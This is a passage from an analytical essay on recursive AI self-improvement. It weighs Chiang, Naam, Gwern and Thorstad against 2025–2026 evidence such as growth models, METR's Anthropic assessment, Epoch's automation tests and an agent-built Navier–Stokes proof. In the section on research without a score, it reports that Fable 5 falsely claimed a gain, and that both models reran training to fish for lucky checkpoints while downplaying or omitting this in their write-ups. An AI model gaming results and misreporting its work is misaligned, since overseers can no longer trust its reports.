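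This calculation is flawed because the AI took four units of work to build, so a team that could do only one unit would never have built it. If the team can do four units, the AI can do eight in the same time, and its successor has an intelligence of √8, or about 2.83. The next ones reach 3.36 and 3.67, and the series approaches 4. The square law therefore still prevents an explosion in this model, though each AI is more intelligent than its maker. In Naam's second post, which starts from a mind of intelligence 1 that can create one of intelligence 2, progress also levels off under almost every rule in which difficulty grows faster than intelligence.

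The leveling off depends on each AI starting its design from scratch. If it can build on earlier work, going from 2 to 3 takes five units of work instead of nine. The work needed for each small improvement then grows in proportion to intelligence, but so does the ability to do that work, so progress continues at a steady pace.

The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, objected that the 70 percent figure can't be literally true, because an AI could copy itself with almost no effort and the copy would be 100 percent as intelligent. Gwern also pointed out that Naam assumed a fixed amount of computing. If the next improvement takes more computation, the AI can use more computers. It also doesn't need perfect solutions. Finding the shortest route through many cities is very hard, but by 2007 a program had found a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05 percent of the shortest.

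Gwern's most persuasive point is that gains in intelligence can have huge consequences even when returns diminish. A human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, and each extra neuron probably adds less than the one before, but the difference was enough for humans to reach the moon. In chess, a program that scores 94 percent against the world champion in single games would win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches.

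Copying an AI is a serious problem for both Chiang's and Naam's arguments, because it supplies the many minds that Chiang thought innovation needs. Buying more computers does less to support the case for an intelligence explosion, because an AI that needs more chips has to wait for factories to make them. Its growth then depends on how fast industry can expand.

### Thorstad's case against fast growth

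Thorstad begins with how much growth a singularity would need. In his definition, machine intelligence has to grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds the human level by orders of magnitude. A thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years at 2 percent growth a year, twenty years if intelligence doubled every two years, and less than eighteen months in Bostrom's model. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, and he warns against extending a rising curve indefinitely. A 1960 model of the world's accelerating population growth, for example, predicted an infinite population by 2026.

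Thorstad's main evidence is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Computer chips improved at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of eighteen, and companies made up the difference with far more researchers and money. He argues that AI systems doing research would face the same decline, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

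He adds that one slow component can limit the speed of a whole process. If nine tenths of an algorithm's work becomes instantaneous and the rest can't be sped up, the algorithm runs only ten times faster. Chipmakers also face physical limits, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Thorstad then examines two philosophers' arguments for a singularity. David Chalmers held that any increase in intelligence brings a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he compared Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when many easy discoveries remained, and that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing such systems. Bostrom assumed that computers had doubled in capability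 every eighteen months with roughly constant effort, which would mean that improvement gets easier as systems get better. The eighteenfold fall in research productivity shows that it gets harder.

Thorstad's argument is better than Chiang's in two ways. Chiang mostly argued that nobody had given a good reason to expect an intelligence explosion, while Thorstad has measurements that count against one. Thorstad's argument also applies equally to one AI working alone and to a million working together, where Chiang's was weakest.

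Harris summarized Thorstad's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one commenter pointed out that standard economic models predict accelerating growth even when ideas get harder to find, provided AI can do most human work and the proceeds can pay for more AI. Another replied that Thorstad had presented diminishing returns as one of several reasons to ask for a strong argument, and had never called them decisive.

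*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* sets out a model of this kind:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labor and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AIs do the research on a fixed stock of computers, C, then L equals C times A, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. The equation becomes:

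dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent of A is above 1 and growth explodes, whereas a larger β makes growth slower than exponential. With λ at 0.7, for example, growth explodes if β is 0.4 but not if it is 0.9. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the two outcomes as doublings that come faster and faster or slower and slower.

Thorstad's figures for drugs and chips are good evidence that β is above zero, but an explosion depends on whether β is above λ. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks matters most for the computers that researchers need for experiments, which the model leaves out. A million AI researchers with nothing to run their experiments on would make little progress. Another commenter on the forum complained that it was unclear what evidence, short of an explosion, could satisfy Thorstad. Measurements of how much AI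 research speeds up when AIs do more of it would be good initial evidence.

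## What AI systems that help build AI show about the essay's claims, 2023–2026

Yudkowsky in 2008 and Chiang in 2021 both wrote about a program that rewrites its own code. AI companies have instead trained large language models that help their researchers write code, run experiments and train the next model. The laboratory as a whole improves, including its staff, chips and models, but no single program edits itself. So people now argue about how much of a laboratory's research AI can do and how much sooner better models arrive because of it.

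Chiang's compiler example doesn't fit this arrangement well, because a laboratory, unlike a compiler, comes up with new designs. His account of civilization fits better. Engineers have long used one generation of computers to design the next, and a language model could be another such tool, at least while people still do an essential part of the work.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. He cites a technical paper's argument that any automated process of improvement relies on a signal that can stand in for a person's judgment. A program's running time and a test score are both such signals. Much of the evidence since 2025 depends on which parts of AI research have such a signal.

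### When progress in software would speed up

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson work out what it would take for such a loop to keep accelerating. They assume that AI does all of a laboratory's research and that the laboratory's stock of chips stays fixed, so progress has to come from software, meaning better architectures, training methods and data. As in the growth model from the previous section, more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If doubling research effort more than doubles software efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before, but if it less than doubles efficiency, each takes longer.

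Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. In the growth model, r equals λ/β, and past growth rates give a way to estimate it:

r = λ/β = (growth rate of software efficiency) / (growth rate of research effort)

This holds while efficiency grows at a steady rate, because the added effort must then exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If efficiency doubled every year while effort doubled every two years, r would be 2. The table shows what happens after AI takes over the research if the first doubling takes a year and λ is 0.7.

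| β | r | First doubling | Second | Third | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.75 | 12 months | 9.7 months | 7.9 months | 1.8 months |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 12 months | 13.8 months | 15.8 months | 41.8 months |

Eth and Davidson compared the two growth rates in several areas of machine learning and computer science, measuring effort by the number of human researchers. They concluded that r is likely above 1, which would allow far better AI within months on the same chips.

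The data don't support a claim stronger than "likely." A count of researchers is a crude measure of research, and laboratories were also buying more chips for experiments in those years. The method may therefore credit researchers with some progress that came from the added chips, whereas the scenario holds the supply of chips fixed. Eth and Davidson discuss two related obstacles: fixed chips limit how many experiments can run at once, and training a new model can take months. They answer that better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs in the past and could keep doing so.

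### Signs of acceleration

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, was an early and modest example of the loop. Gemini language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the best versions are changed again. DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23 percent faster, which cut total training time by 1 percent. A gain that small is closer to Chiang's compiler than to an intelligence explosion. The task was also easy to score, since engineers only wanted the same calculation done faster.

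AI's share of the work has grown quickly since then. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI's model picked training settings and chips for a smaller model and ran the training script after a brief prompt. An OpenAI employee later qualified the company's account. Anthropic said in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software. That is a large change in how programmers work, but the percentage doesn't measure research progress. Claude could raise it by writing code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write, which may not advance research.

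Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that staff from the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, trying to measure how fast its models were improving. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

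The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. After October 2025 the scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. On these figures, AI alone had raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times the old one, since 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

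Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. Salvaggio calls the report "commissioned by Anthropic", but METR says it took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models.

METR has also contradicted Anthropic in public, judging in May 2026 that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR staff thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment. The redactions are a bigger problem than the question of METR's independence. METR saw no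 bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check the finding that matters most to whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

The blogger nostalgebraist offered a more ordinary explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of comments on LessWrong. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models that learn by trial and error to reason at length before answering. Coding agents were still too weak to have caused that. Anthropic's scores began a similar acceleration in late 2025, so perhaps the same technique took effect later there. METR itself thought causes other than AI had contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. An intelligence explosion would require continuing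 speedups, but on nostalgebraist's account each company's progress has sped up once.

In November 2026, OpenAI published a different kind of measurement, the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its basic training but before any training on particular tasks. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The models' perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, fell by about 2 percent a year before the change and about 14 percent a year after it.

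The change is striking, but its cause is unclear. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. A model followed in about March 2026 that OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A company catching up on delayed human work would produce the same bend in the curve. gw offered this as the default explanation that any alternative would have to improve on, without insisting that it was right.

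Two indexes of overall capability show no matching bend. METR's staff hypothesized in December that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Capability can also differ between models with similar loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, the training by trial and error that follows pretraining.

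### Research without a score

A laboratory can work much faster and still need its researchers. Two experiments in 2026 tested more directly whether AI could do the researchers' job.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a better way of training a language model after its pretraining. Epoch compared their methods with a recent human method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper on that method or could use the internet. Assessed generously, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training, and Epoch credited it with 15 percent after adjusting for this. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model reported that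 it had.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky result would look like progress. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted them. Anyone who delegates research to such a system therefore has to check all of its work. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training still fell short of its results, as did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the text. This suggests that a lack of ideas was not the models' only problem, since they also struggled to carry out an idea that people had already shown to work.

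*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on questions that, unlike Epoch's task, had no score. The questions came from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus extra money for chips. The researchers who wrote those papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would. They gave one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

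The agents handled the engineering very well. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed all but one of the technical faults they met, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that they would get stuck in errors. But they showed poor judgment, giving up their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and leaving more than half of their model budget unspent. An AI reviewer rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds, and the agents responded by adding caveats when they should have started again. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

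Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, but bias probably doesn't explain the grades, because the AI reviewer found many of the same faults. It matters more that nobody outside the companies knows how much of AI development depends on open-ended research, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. Chiang argued that programmers can't optimize a system if they don't know what would count as better. But much of a laboratory's work has clear goals, such as faster code, lower loss and higher scores, and AI already helps a lot with these. If the biggest advances depend on deciding what to try and when to abandon it, the agents of mid-2026 could not yet do the most important part of the work.

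They may not stay that way for long. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models earned 65 percent of the available marks on a set of Epoch's regular work tasks in October. In an earlier attempt in February, AI had failed every task an Epoch researcher gave it.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Chiang thought that large advances need many minds, and the best reply was that a company can copy an AI. OpenAI did this in September 2026, when about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The problem concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The agents proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer checked the proof. Live Science reported on the work that month in "Why would you ruin your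 career?".

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours did about a hundred years of continuous work, as long as Chiang's imaginary programmer spent in the locked room, and the result was far from ordinary. This is strong evidence against Chiang's example, but it fits his broader view that progress takes many minds, although those minds didn't have to be human.

The origin of the method is disputed. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. If Buckmaster is right, the agents completed an idea that began with other researchers, much as Chiang said scientists do. If not, they may have found the method themselves, though their training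 included a great deal of human mathematics. In either case, the agents did an enormous amount of difficult work themselves.

Salvaggio doubts that copies of an AI would work like a crowd. He argues that agents with the same training tend to settle on the same ideas, and that without new input the loop degrades like a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. The Navier–Stokes proof shows that copies can explore widely enough to solve at least one very hard problem. But mathematicians can easily reject bad ideas with a proof checker, and AI researchers usually have no equivalent test. The shadowed NeurIPS papers better support Salvaggio's view, because models from two rival companies failed in similar ways, and it isn't clear that more copies of either would have helped.

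### How strong the loop is

In Ramez Naam's earlier calculation, each AI designed a less intelligent successor. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam now accepts that AI is helping to improve AI, but he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. If his measure is comparable to Eth and Davidson's r, his estimate puts r between 0.1 and 0.2. Doubling research effort would then make software only 7 to 15 percent more efficient, while an explosion would require a gain of more than 100 percent.

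So two serious estimates of nearly the same thing differ at least fivefold. Naam wrote before METR's assessment and OpenAI's loss data appeared, and his claim that there was no sign of acceleration looks weaker now. He acknowledged that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. His main argument is consistent with a doubling of the pace, because a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up research. The argument would be in doubt if the speedup kept growing from one generation of models to the next without a matching increase in people and chips.

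In response to METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Previously, the most bullish of them had given even odds of this happening before 2029. This is a big revision to base largely on one very uncertain estimate, especially when delayed gains from reasoning training might explain part of the acceleration.

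Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who also worked on the NeurIPS experiment, took a position between these in their November 2026 essay "The missing quadrant in responses to AI". They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. This fits the evidence of 2026 well, since the acceleration METR found was on well-specified tasks and the NeurIPS agents failed because they lacked judgment.

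They also argue that human and organizational change will determine how quickly AI has its effects. This is more convincing for hospitals and schools than for AI laboratories, which can adopt their own models immediately and have strong reasons to do so.

### Chiang's later views

Chiang has written and spoken about AI repeatedly since 2021, mostly on questions other than self-improvement. In 2023 he described large language models as "a blurry JPEG of the web", because they rephrase what they have learned and lose accuracy in the process. He went further in *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*, a January 2025 interview with Crockett (2025). He said that more data and processing power were bringing diminishing returns, and that language models "don't become capable of actual reasoning". He thought they reasoned no more than a telephone switchboard does, and he saw no good evidence that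 they would become reliable.

This claim was stronger than the 2021 essay needed, and it has aged worse. An AI system that solves a Millennium Prize problem with a proof that a computer can check is reasoning in any practical sense. Chiang's doubts about reliability have held up better, as the inflated results in Epoch's test show.

In June 2026 Chiang argued in The Atlantic that language models are not conscious. Toohey (2026) summarizes the essay in *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word*. A model can write a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan without bringing either man to life, and Chiang thinks the helpful chatbot is just as fictional. He may well be right, but a system doesn't need to be conscious to do AI research.

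In October 2026, Chiang discussed fiction about AI with the novelist Charlie Jane Anders in *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype*. He told her that it is easy to see how AI helps capital against labor but very hard to see the reverse, a concern that goes back to his 2017 essay.

Chiang does not seem to have returned to self-improvement on any of these occasions. His remark about diminishing returns comes closest. If diminishing returns had applied to every training method, they would have been a good reason to expect AI-led research to stall, but reinforcement learning was already producing large gains.
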